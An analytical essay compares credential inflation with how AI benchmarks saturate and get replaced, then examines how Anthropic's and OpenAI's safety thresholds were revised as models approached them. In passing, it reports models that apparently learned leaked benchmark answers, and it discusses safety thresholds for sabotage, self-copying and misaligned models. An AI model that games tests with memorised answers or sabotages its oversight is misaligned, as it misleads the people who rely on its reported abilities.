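The best-supported claim about credentials is that employers demand more for the same job when qualified applicants are plentiful. Modestino and colleagues found this in a recession and in a recovery, within the same firms and job titles, and in two natural experiments. The claim that requirements never fall has the weakest support. However, Collins was writing about most of a century of American schooling, and a seven-year study can't rule out a slower, lasting rise in requirements beneath the cyclical changes. His claim that the work itself stayed the same is also still disputed, because the job advertisements don't describe the work in enough detail to settle it.

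How much employers raise their requirements depends on more than the number of applicants. Modestino and colleagues found that requirements rose more during the recession in occupations where workers stay longer, training takes more time and skill makes a bigger difference to pay. Employers in these occupations lose more from a poor hire. Requirements also rose more where union contracts covered more workers, apparently because employers who couldn't lower starting pay asked for better applicants at the same wage. Similarly, when more products qualify, a software buyer with a fixed budget might ask for a higher score instead of a lower price.

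The cost of assessing applicants' skills directly also affects whether employers require degrees. Modestino and colleagues cite industry estimates of $1,000 to $5,500 per hire, much of it for interviews and other screening. An employer with 200 applicants can't afford to interview them all, so even a crude filter such as a degree may save more than the employer loses by missing good candidates. If screening were nearly free, the employer could test all 200 and ignore the degree.

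### Where AI models differ from graduates

For many uses of AI, screening is nearly free. The hospital that tried out software on 400 patient messages could test thirty models instead of two. At 500 tokens per message, each model would read 200,000 tokens. Even at $10 per million input tokens, the highest price among the 26 leading models on GPQA Diamond, reading the messages would cost $60 for all thirty. The models' answers would cost extra, and staff would have to decide how urgent each message was, but only once. The hospital could then repeat the test whenever a developer released an update.

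With trials this cheap, a buyer has less need to raise the threshold on a public test. Direct testing costs more when the important mistakes are rare or when an AI agent works for days on a single task. Buyers then face a problem more like an employer's, and are more likely to use a public score as a filter.

Copying makes drift more likely in another way. Ten hospitals that each want a graduate need ten graduates, but all ten can use the same model at once. Buyers therefore avoid most of the wait that limited employers' demands in the search example. If the best model costs about the same as an adequate one, a buyer can demand the higher score without paying more.

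Buyers may also be slower to lower such a requirement again. Employers relaxed their degree requirements when unemployment fell and graduates became harder to find, but a model doesn't become scarce because one more hospital uses it. A price rise, a shortage of computing power or a developer's decision to withdraw a model could have a similar effect to a tight labor market. Without one of these, buyers wouldn't face the pressure that led employers to relax their requirements, and a threshold for AI models could be more likely than a degree requirement to stay high once raised.

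AI models are also replaced much sooner than workers. A person keeps a degree for life, and people hired under an old rule can stay in their jobs for decades after it changes. A developer may replace a model within months, and a buyer can move all its work to the new version at once. Pass marks could therefore rise as much in a year as degree requirements rose over a generation. A buyer that finds its requirement too high can lower it just as fast. But frequent replacement gives buyers less time for the learning that Lange and Topel describe, although what a buyer learns about one copy of a model applies to every other copy.

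A benchmark resembles an exit exam more than a degree, because a model normally learns nothing from an evaluation, whereas the courses at Los Andes gave students skills that employers paid for. Studies of people who scored close to a pass mark are therefore a better guide to AI evaluations than studies of years spent in school. If the difference between the diploma and the GED comes from how much employers already know, a pass should be worth most to a developer with no track record, which may need the score to get a trial at all.

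## Whether capability benchmarks are replaced because many models pass them

Capability benchmarks change much faster than degree requirements. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines 57 model cards, the documents developers publish with new models, from seven companies' flagship releases between 2024 and 2026. Only a third of a card's results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship. For the rest, the company had changed the benchmark, the version or subset it used, or the software for running it. If developers value a pass mainly as a mark of rank, they can be expected to drop a benchmark once many models do well on it, and to keep a flawed one that still separates the leaders.

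### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues made the widest count of saturated benchmarks. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, kept those used in at least five reports, and added others to fill gaps such as multilingual tests. Of the resulting 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those reached 0.9, which they call very high.

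The count depends heavily on how the study treats the size of a test. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test with 10,000 questions. The standard error of the gap between them, a measure of how much of it could be luck, is

SE = √[(0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10)/n].

The study replaces the number of questions, n, with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. A benchmark with 10,000 questions is therefore treated as having 100, which gives a standard error of 4 percentage points. The two-point gap is then about half a standard error (R = 0.49), and the index, exp(−R²), is 0.78, which counts as high. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, R is 4.9 and the index is practically zero. Two points on such a test are 200 questions, so a buyer could be confident that the first model is better at questions of this kind.

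Using the full number of questions multiplies R² by √n, which raises the index to the power √n. The table applies this to five benchmarks from the study's worked examples.

| Benchmark | Questions | Index in the study | Index with the full number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
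| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The study's own sensitivity table shows the same pattern. With the full number of questions, the benchmarks' ranking by saturation stays similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) stay in the same band. The other 49 must have moved to a lower band, because the change can only lower an index. A benchmark with an index below 0.9 would need fewer than 12 questions to stay above 0.7, and the smallest benchmarks in the study have a few dozen. The headline count of 29 would therefore fall to 14 at most.

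Using the full number of questions isn't necessarily right either, because it accounts only for error from the selection of questions, and a model's score also varies with the prompt and the software around it. The study gives good evidence that the leading models' scores are close on many benchmarks, but weaker evidence that nobody can tell those models apart.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those released in the previous two years, but that difference could be due to chance. In a joint analysis of all the factors, though, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. How often researchers cited a benchmark made no clear difference to saturation once the study accounted for age.

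Hiding the test questions didn't seem to help, but only four benchmarks in the sample did so, too few to rule out even a large benefit. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The study gave ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles, as an example of a test that had lasted. That is no longer true of at least the first version, ARC-AGI-1, on which ten models share a score of 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, which runs to November 20, 2026.

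The study doesn't record whether anyone stopped using the saturated benchmarks. For that, it is necessary to look at individual cases.

### From ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, tests whether a model can work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal.

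The ARC Prize Foundation was preparing ARC-AGI-3 before many models did well on ARC-AGI-2. At the end of 2025, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) could report 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation must have started work on ARC-AGI-3 well before then, because it wrote its own game engine and tested the games on about 500 members of the public before launch.

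The foundation's annual contest also has a pass mark of 85% for its grand prize. In 2024, when the contest used ARC-AGI-1, the top score was 53.5%. In 2025 the foundation kept the 85% requirement but switched to ARC-AGI-2, on which the winning team scored 24%. This made the prize harder to win, but it can't have been a response to many entrants passing, because no contestant had met the earlier requirement. The decision may have been influenced by OpenAI's o3, which had made a breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 outside the contest.

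The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two main reasons for the new test. The new test covers abilities that the older puzzles don't, such as exploring an unfamiliar environment and choosing a goal, and the older puzzles may no longer measure what they used to. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, so a new puzzle closely resembles ones the model has already seen. In one verification run, Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the puzzle's colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the number code. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training, but the run doesn't show how much this raised its score.

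Suspected overfitting is a loss of construct validity, the second of the four reasons for a threshold to move. The wider range of abilities is closer to the third reason, a more demanding job, although the change came from the foundation choosing a broader target, not from users giving models harder work.

The paper also describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as "a moving target" that requires new versions of the test. The foundation compares models with a fixed human standard, but it looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't. A test built this way needs replacing whenever AI catches up, even if only one model passes it. A buyer who copied this approach would keep raising the requirement without asking whether the work had changed.

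ARC-AGI-3 itself lasted about six months as a hard test.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score with the standard setup | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier models | under 1% | under 1% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The standard scores for November are ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the setups differ. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the setup adapted to OpenAI's system, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long histories. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points on the standard setup but trails by about two when each model's highest score is compared.

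ARC Prize began to report both setups after a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the standard setup, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI then ran the test with its own settings and argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that uniform conditions kept the comparison fair. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the change, which fits the fourth reason, inconvenience, but it also had a fair point, because customers who buy the model can use the same settings. A buyer who sets a pass mark therefore has to specify the setup too, or a developer can meet the mark with a less able model.

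Six models on ARC Prize's list now score above 96% on ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation is considering what its next test should measure, such as whether AI systems can improve themselves. This replacement will come after several models have passed, as we would expect if benchmarks drift like credentials. But the foundation also announced a new target for ARC-AGI-3 when hardly any model had passed the previous test, so the order of events won't show that the number of passing models caused the replacement.

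### Whether rankings survive a change of test

Across 264,761 questions, Paul found that model rankings stayed largely the same when the questions were paraphrased, with rank correlations above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. But two models that both scored 100% differed about 40-fold in their sensitivity to paraphrasing, so a buyer who expects users to phrase questions in unusual ways could have reason to prefer the less sensitive one.

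ARC Prize's list allows a similar check on a bigger change of test, from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3, because it has scores on both for nineteen models. Of the 170 pairs of models with different ARC-AGI-2 scores, 148 rank in the same order on ARC-AGI-3, a rank correlation of 0.74. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the list includes both very strong and fairly weak models. The exceptions are large. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. The list mixes results from different setups, which probably explains part of that reversal.

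A buyer choosing between those two models by their ARC-AGI-2 scores would have picked the one that did far worse at unfamiliar games. The new test supplied information that the old one lacked about work that resembles the games, but the old scores were still as good a guide as before to work that resembles the grid puzzles.

New tests also tend to widen the gaps between leading models. Gemini 3 Deep Think was three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 and almost 16 points ahead on ARC-AGI-2. This fits both explanations, since a wider gap is useful both for ranking developers and for measuring ability more precisely.

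### From SWE-bench Verified to Pro, and away from Pro

By 2026, SWE-bench Verified had both problems, with leaders too close to rank and faults in the test. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed its public leaderboard as of July 30. The top two entries had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten had all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish them. Among the top thirty, no entry was statistically distinguishable from the one just below it. The same method separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs on the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a leaderboard with a much wider range of ability.

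Checking the answers more strictly didn't restore a clear order. Dong and colleagues used results from a project that had strengthened the tests for each task. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing solutions, while agents with adjacent ranks near the top typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. After the correction, the leading group shrank from 23 agents to five, but agents with adjacent ranks were still too close to order reliably.

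When OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February, it cited the faults and the leaked answers, not the crowding. As an example, it reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced it.

Later scores have made this explanation more convincing. OpenAI's audit found at least 82 faulty tasks, which leaves 418 sound ones, or 83.6% of the benchmark. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, gives Claude Fable 5's score as 95.0%, or about 475 tasks. Unless the audit was too harsh, the model must have passed at least 57 of the faulty tasks. It may have memorized the original solutions, or it may have guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code. Guessing well is a useful skill, but a buyer can't tell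 from the score which it did.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI then examined the tasks, an automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken, while teams of five engineers per task identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of Pro is broken. Many of the faults had also appeared in Verified, such as tests that require details the description omits. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

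The replacement had the same faults, which is evidence that the first switch didn't fix them. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motive, because OpenAI had found fewer leaked answers in Pro and had admitted that Pro wasn't perfect.

The withdrawal is the clearest case against crowding as the cause. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected published scores in August. On Pro, Claude Opus 5 had 79.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 73.0% and Qwen3.8-Max 67.7%. These scores were far enough apart that a developer who wanted to rank the leading models had good reason to keep the test. But OpenAI's model was behind its rival's, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to question the test. That motive doesn't make the broken tasks valid, and OpenAI described its method in enough detail for others to criticize it. Still, an audit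 by someone who doesn't sell models would carry more weight.

### What developers stop reporting

Most benchmarks disappear from developers' reports without an audit or an announcement. Agarwal and Jain compared Indian models with four of the world's highest-ranked models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The Indian company Sarvam AI reports that its largest model scores 90.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 98.6% on MATH-500. It reports that a smaller model scores 92.1% on HumanEval, a programming test. None of the four leading models has a published score on any of these tests.

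The gap is visible on tests that both groups report. On GPQA Diamond, Sarvam's largest model scores 78.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.1%. With tools, Sarvam's model scores 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7%.

These silent omissions are the best evidence for the credential view among capability benchmarks. A developer announces scores largely to show that its new model is better than others, and it gains little by publishing a score of 92% on a test where many models score above 90%. MMLU tests knowledge that is no less useful to customers than before. But these tests are also old, have well-known faults and cost money to run, so a developer could be leaving them out for other reasons too.

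Agarwal and Jain warn against assuming that a benchmark is saturated because a developer doesn't report it. Claude Opus 5 has the highest SWE-bench Pro score in their comparison but is missing from three other coding benchmarks because Anthropic doesn't publish results for them. A reader who saw only those three could conclude that the model was weak at coding. At least two of the three still separated models well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0% on DeepSWE and 80.5% on Vibe Code Bench, far from the maximum.

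 With that much room left at the top, saturation is an unlikely reason for the omission.

Saturation doesn't always lead developers to drop a test, either. GPQA Diamond has a high saturation index by the study's default method, and leading developers were still publishing scores on it in August 2026. Companies also differed on whether to keep reporting SWE-bench Verified. Dong and colleagues date the last flagship model card that reported it to April 2026, two months after OpenAI stopped. *Vibe Coding*, published in August, describes Anthropic as still announcing a Verified score on release day while other companies mostly didn't. If similar scores among the top models were enough to make companies drop a benchmark, competitors looking at the same leaderboard should have dropped it at about the same time.

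Selective reporting could also make models look better than they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for this by estimating models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimize for and ten that they weren't. The first group gave only slightly higher estimates, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks the comparison could have missed a modest effect. It also doesn't show why a developer stops reporting a test.

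A public retirement procedure would make it easier to judge why a benchmark was dropped, because anyone who wanted to drop it would have to name a fault or admit that there wasn't one. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers number their versions, plan for retirement from the start and allow appeals against retirement decisions.

### Replacing a benchmark and raising a pass mark

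Apart from the ARC contest, which awards a prize, these cases concern tests that researchers and developers use to track progress. When such a test disappears, no model is removed from a hospital or barred from sale as a result. No buyer or regulator in these cases raised a required score because too many models had reached it.

Replacing a benchmark can still make a pass mark harder to reach by accident. Suppose a company requires its coding assistant to score 80% on SWE-bench Verified, then switches to SWE-bench Pro because developers no longer publish Verified scores. According to *Vibe Coding*, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 88.6% on Verified and 69.2% on Pro, while Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0% and 80.0%. If the company keeps the 80% requirement, Opus 4.8 fails and Fable 5 only just passes, although neither the models nor the company's work has changed.

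Regulators that write benchmarks into their rules face the opposite risk. In slides on their study, Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists often can't keep up as benchmarks go stale. They consider saturation most harmful on tests with known faults, because it creates false confidence that a question about ability is settled. Agarwal and Jain propose that India require publicly funded developers to report scores on a set list of benchmarks, with regular reviews. If reviewers removed a test simply because every model passed it, they would turn a check on whether models have an ability into a comparison between models.

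A buyer who needs to compare the leading models may be able to do so without a higher pass mark. Dong and colleagues examined ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. The ten best models fell into three statistically distinct groups when judged by points. When the researchers instead counted any solution that beat the median human contestant as a pass, the differences disappeared, and five models passed 39 of the 40 contests.

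They then raised the pass mark to the level of each contest's human winner. This split the ten best of the newer models into two groups, but 73% of the newer models and 89% of those released before 2026 failed every contest. A buyer looking for a cheap model that was good enough would have learned nothing about most of the candidates. Giving extra credit for how far a solution beat the median human restored the three groups and kept the weaker models' scores informative.

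This method works only if a task produces something measurable, such as speed or points. Dong and colleagues found this in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified. Where the method works, a buyer can keep the pass mark at the level the job requires and use the extra credit to choose among the models that reach it.

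## What happened to safety thresholds when models reached them

Reaching a safety threshold can require a developer to hold back a model, whereas a high score on GPQA Diamond does not. In 2025 and 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached some safety thresholds and came close to others. Both companies strengthened their safeguards when this happened, and both also rewrote thresholds that their models had not yet reached.

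A revision tightens a capability threshold if it requires safeguards at a lower level of ability or requires stronger ones. It loosens the threshold if it requires safeguards only at a higher level of ability, allows weaker ones or makes them optional. A revision can also clarify the wording without moving the threshold, or make it harder for outsiders to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold. Some revisions do two of these at once.

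### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund compare versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI. They quote the company's earlier description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely open.

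In its revision log, Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions up to May 26, 2026. The table gives the main changes since the first.

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic tests for dangerous abilities every six months instead of every three | It wants to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests | Loosened |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold covers substantial help to state weapons programs with moderate resources, and the AI research threshold becomes two | It wants to show which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Tightened and clarified |
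| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state | None in the log | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause, redefines the AI research threshold and turns some future safeguards into recommendations | Some safeguards make sense only if other companies match them | Mostly loosened, with more reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The AI research threshold refers to progress in AI, not to researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Clarified |
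| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside reviews of risk reports and approves the reviewers | None in the log | Tightened oversight |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | It wants to "better track the threat model of concern" | Direction not stated in the log |

Anthropic seems to have changed a requirement in version 2.2 of its policy because it was inconvenient. The new version, which took effect on May 14, 2025, narrowed the list of attackers that the company's security had to stop under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month. The company calls the change minor, and the policy had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The rest of the standard took effect, and Anthropic didn't raise the threshold to avoid it.

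### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic activated ASL-3 without proof that any of its models needed it. Its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" between evidence that a model is safe and evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic's models know enough biology to pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But a pass isn't strong evidence of high risk either, since a model can answer biology questions without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work.

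A made-up example shows how a test can end up in this position. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could really help a novice make a weapon, and that 99% of models with this ability would pass a biology quiz. If only 10% of models without the ability pass, a pass raises the chance that the new model has it from 20% to 71%. If 90% of them pass, a pass raises it only to 22%. A fail would still be strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, but hardly any models would fail.

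Slower laboratory studies haven't resolved the question, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies end. Anthropic would have this measurement problem even if no other company made AI models, because it doesn't depend on how models rank against each other.

Anthropic added safeguards when tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. In practice this tightened the threshold, because the safeguards applied once the company could no longer rule out the danger, which can happen well before a model is dangerous.

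Anthropic handled doubt about whether a model had crossed its AI research threshold differently. Under the old policy, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do all the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic then had to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the main risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

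As well as relying on that judgment, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report covers some of what an affirmative case would. But because the promise was separate from the threshold, Anthropic could publish the report without accepting that Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4.

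The biology safeguards were practical, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to apply them when it was unsure they were needed. Anthropic may also have had better evidence that a model was below the AI research threshold than that one was below the biology threshold. Its account of Opus 4.6 doesn't show which mattered more.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement. The old policy also had a higher threshold, AI R&D-5, for a model that could bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI development. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, for a model that could "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had already interpreted AI R&D-5 this way, so the remaining threshold is higher than the one Opus 4.6 had approached.

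Anthropic also commits to less when a model reaches the new threshold. It no longer commits to making an affirmative case. It recommends that every developer provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm hasn't become significantly more likely, but commits only to pursuing the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap.

Anthropic's main argument is that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. It also says that the ambiguity of the old thresholds weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. That would be a good reason to replace AI R&D-4 with something easier to measure, but the new threshold is ambiguous too. There is no agreed way to measure a year of AI progress, and Anthropic had to clarify the wording within six weeks. Version 3.1 specifies a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not of researchers' output.

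The two readings can imply very different thresholds. If progress depends equally on research work and computing power, so that doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, then productivity would have to quadruple before progress doubled. Anthropic says the clarification doesn't significantly change the policy, but a reader who had assumed the other meaning would now expect the threshold to apply later.

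Anthropic also weakened its security plans. The next standard in its old policy would have protected models from theft by states, at what the research organization RAND calls Security Level 4. Version 3.0 keeps that level only as an industry-wide recommendation. To show how hard such requirements are to meet alone, Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that Security Level 5 is "currently not possible". This is weak support for dropping the commitment to Level 4, which is less demanding, although Anthropic had other reasons to think it couldn't reach Level 4 in time.

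Williams and Freund found no reduction in the safeguards already in place. Under the old policy, Anthropic could in principle have weakened any of them if competitors were careless. It now promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do.

Anthropic also changed its list of dangers. It added a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage", where a model with access to sensitive systems might manipulate how its successors are trained or used. The new policy drops radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as an ability under assessment. It doesn't explain these removals. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. About six months after the change, OpenAI had a model at its own highest threshold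 for cyber ability.

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to view it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the regular risk reports, which Anthropic has to publish whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. But they think the company has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted public attention and perhaps regulation, and they don't expect a report of high risk to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

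### OpenAI's wording in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of risk. In April 2025 the company removed the two lower levels and rewrote the others. The table compares the main thresholds. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw its makers don't yet know about.

| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
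|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, High | The model finds "high-value exploits against hardened targets" by itself, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | The model removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Probably tightened, but less measurable |
| Cyber, Critical | The model develops zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The model develops them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Tightened |
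| Biological and chemical, High | The model helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps someone with basic training create a threat | The model helps someone with basic training create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Loosened for experts, clarified for novices |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or completes the whole process itself | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself | Loosened |
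| AI research, Critical | The model can "conduct AI research fully autonomously", for example by finding a twofold gain in computing efficiency | The model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or makes a new generation of models possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Loosened and less measurable |
| Persuasion, Critical | The model can "convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest | No threshold | Removed |

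OpenAI also stopped setting High and Critical levels for nuclear and radiological weapons and for a model's ability to survive and copy itself, and moved both to a list of research topics.

OpenAI explained the removals by saying that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, that its analysis of self-copying models wasn't mature enough, and that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle persuasion through rules on how people use its products. Such rules may be a sensible way to deal with political advertising, but they are a less convincing answer to the danger described by the Critical level, because a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests might also talk people out of enforcing the rules.

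OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its safety work. Deleting a level that every new model reaches is just tidying up if reaching it has no consequences, but Medium did have a role on paper. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower. Since 2025, OpenAI can release a model that reaches High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

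The change was smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested in presenting it as the end of a rule against releasing anything above medium risk. OpenAI's old limit applied to a model with its safeguards on, so a model that scored High without them could still qualify for release if the safeguards brought its score down to Medium. OpenAI planned to check this by running the same evaluations with and without safeguards.

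The new rule replaced that second score with a judgment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. This may be a better assessment, since a model that refuses every question on a test would get a low risk score even if attackers could easily get around the refusals. But an outsider could have compared a published score with the Medium limit, and the new rule has no comparable figure for when a risk is sufficiently minimized.

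Critics disagreed more about how much the new framework bound the company than about its structure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written soon after the revision, describes it as clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and much better on the danger from misaligned models inside the company. The post also argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because it generally doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

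Another post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold for AI research would apply too late. The threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months." If that means six months, OpenAI could see two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to act. The post contrasts this with Anthropic's threshold, which requires only a doubling of the pace of progress.

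The post also argues that nobody could measure the speedup. OpenAI doesn't define a generation of models, and the best available estimate of how fast training methods improve ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three. This objection may apply more strongly to Anthropic, because a twofold change is harder to detect than a fivefold one when the normal pace is so uncertain. Anthropic's lower threshold gives earlier warning only if the company can tell when a model has reached it.

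OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in November, is consistent with this criticism. It lists evaluations for Critical ability in biology and cybersecurity, but only for High ability in self-improvement.

Google DeepMind also made its cyber threshold harder to measure. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the threshold if it cut the cost or resources needed for a major attack by a factor of ten or more. The September 2025 wording refers instead to additional expected harm "at severe scale" and gives no figure. The new wording is closer to what people care about, and it isn't clear which version a model would reach first. In the same revision, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a similar category, five months earlier. This suggests that competition doesn't always loosen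 safety rules.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework required the company to slow down until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

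OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra met the threshold, as Anthropic did with its biological weapons threshold. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met it, making Astra the first model the company had placed at Critical.

Ordinary benchmarks couldn't have settled whether Astra had reached the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. That score doesn't show that it can find unknown flaws, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra's training data had included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and asked experts to assess the model on well-protected software. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and developed working attacks from them. The new test fixed a problem with the measurement, and it helped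 place Astra above a threshold that OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid.

The 2025 revision may also have made the finding easier to reach. OpenAI said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", which closely matches the 2025 wording. The 2023 wording required that ability to extend to all software projects, which OpenAI didn't claim. Astra might still have qualified under the other condition, devising new kinds of attack from a general goal, which hadn't changed.

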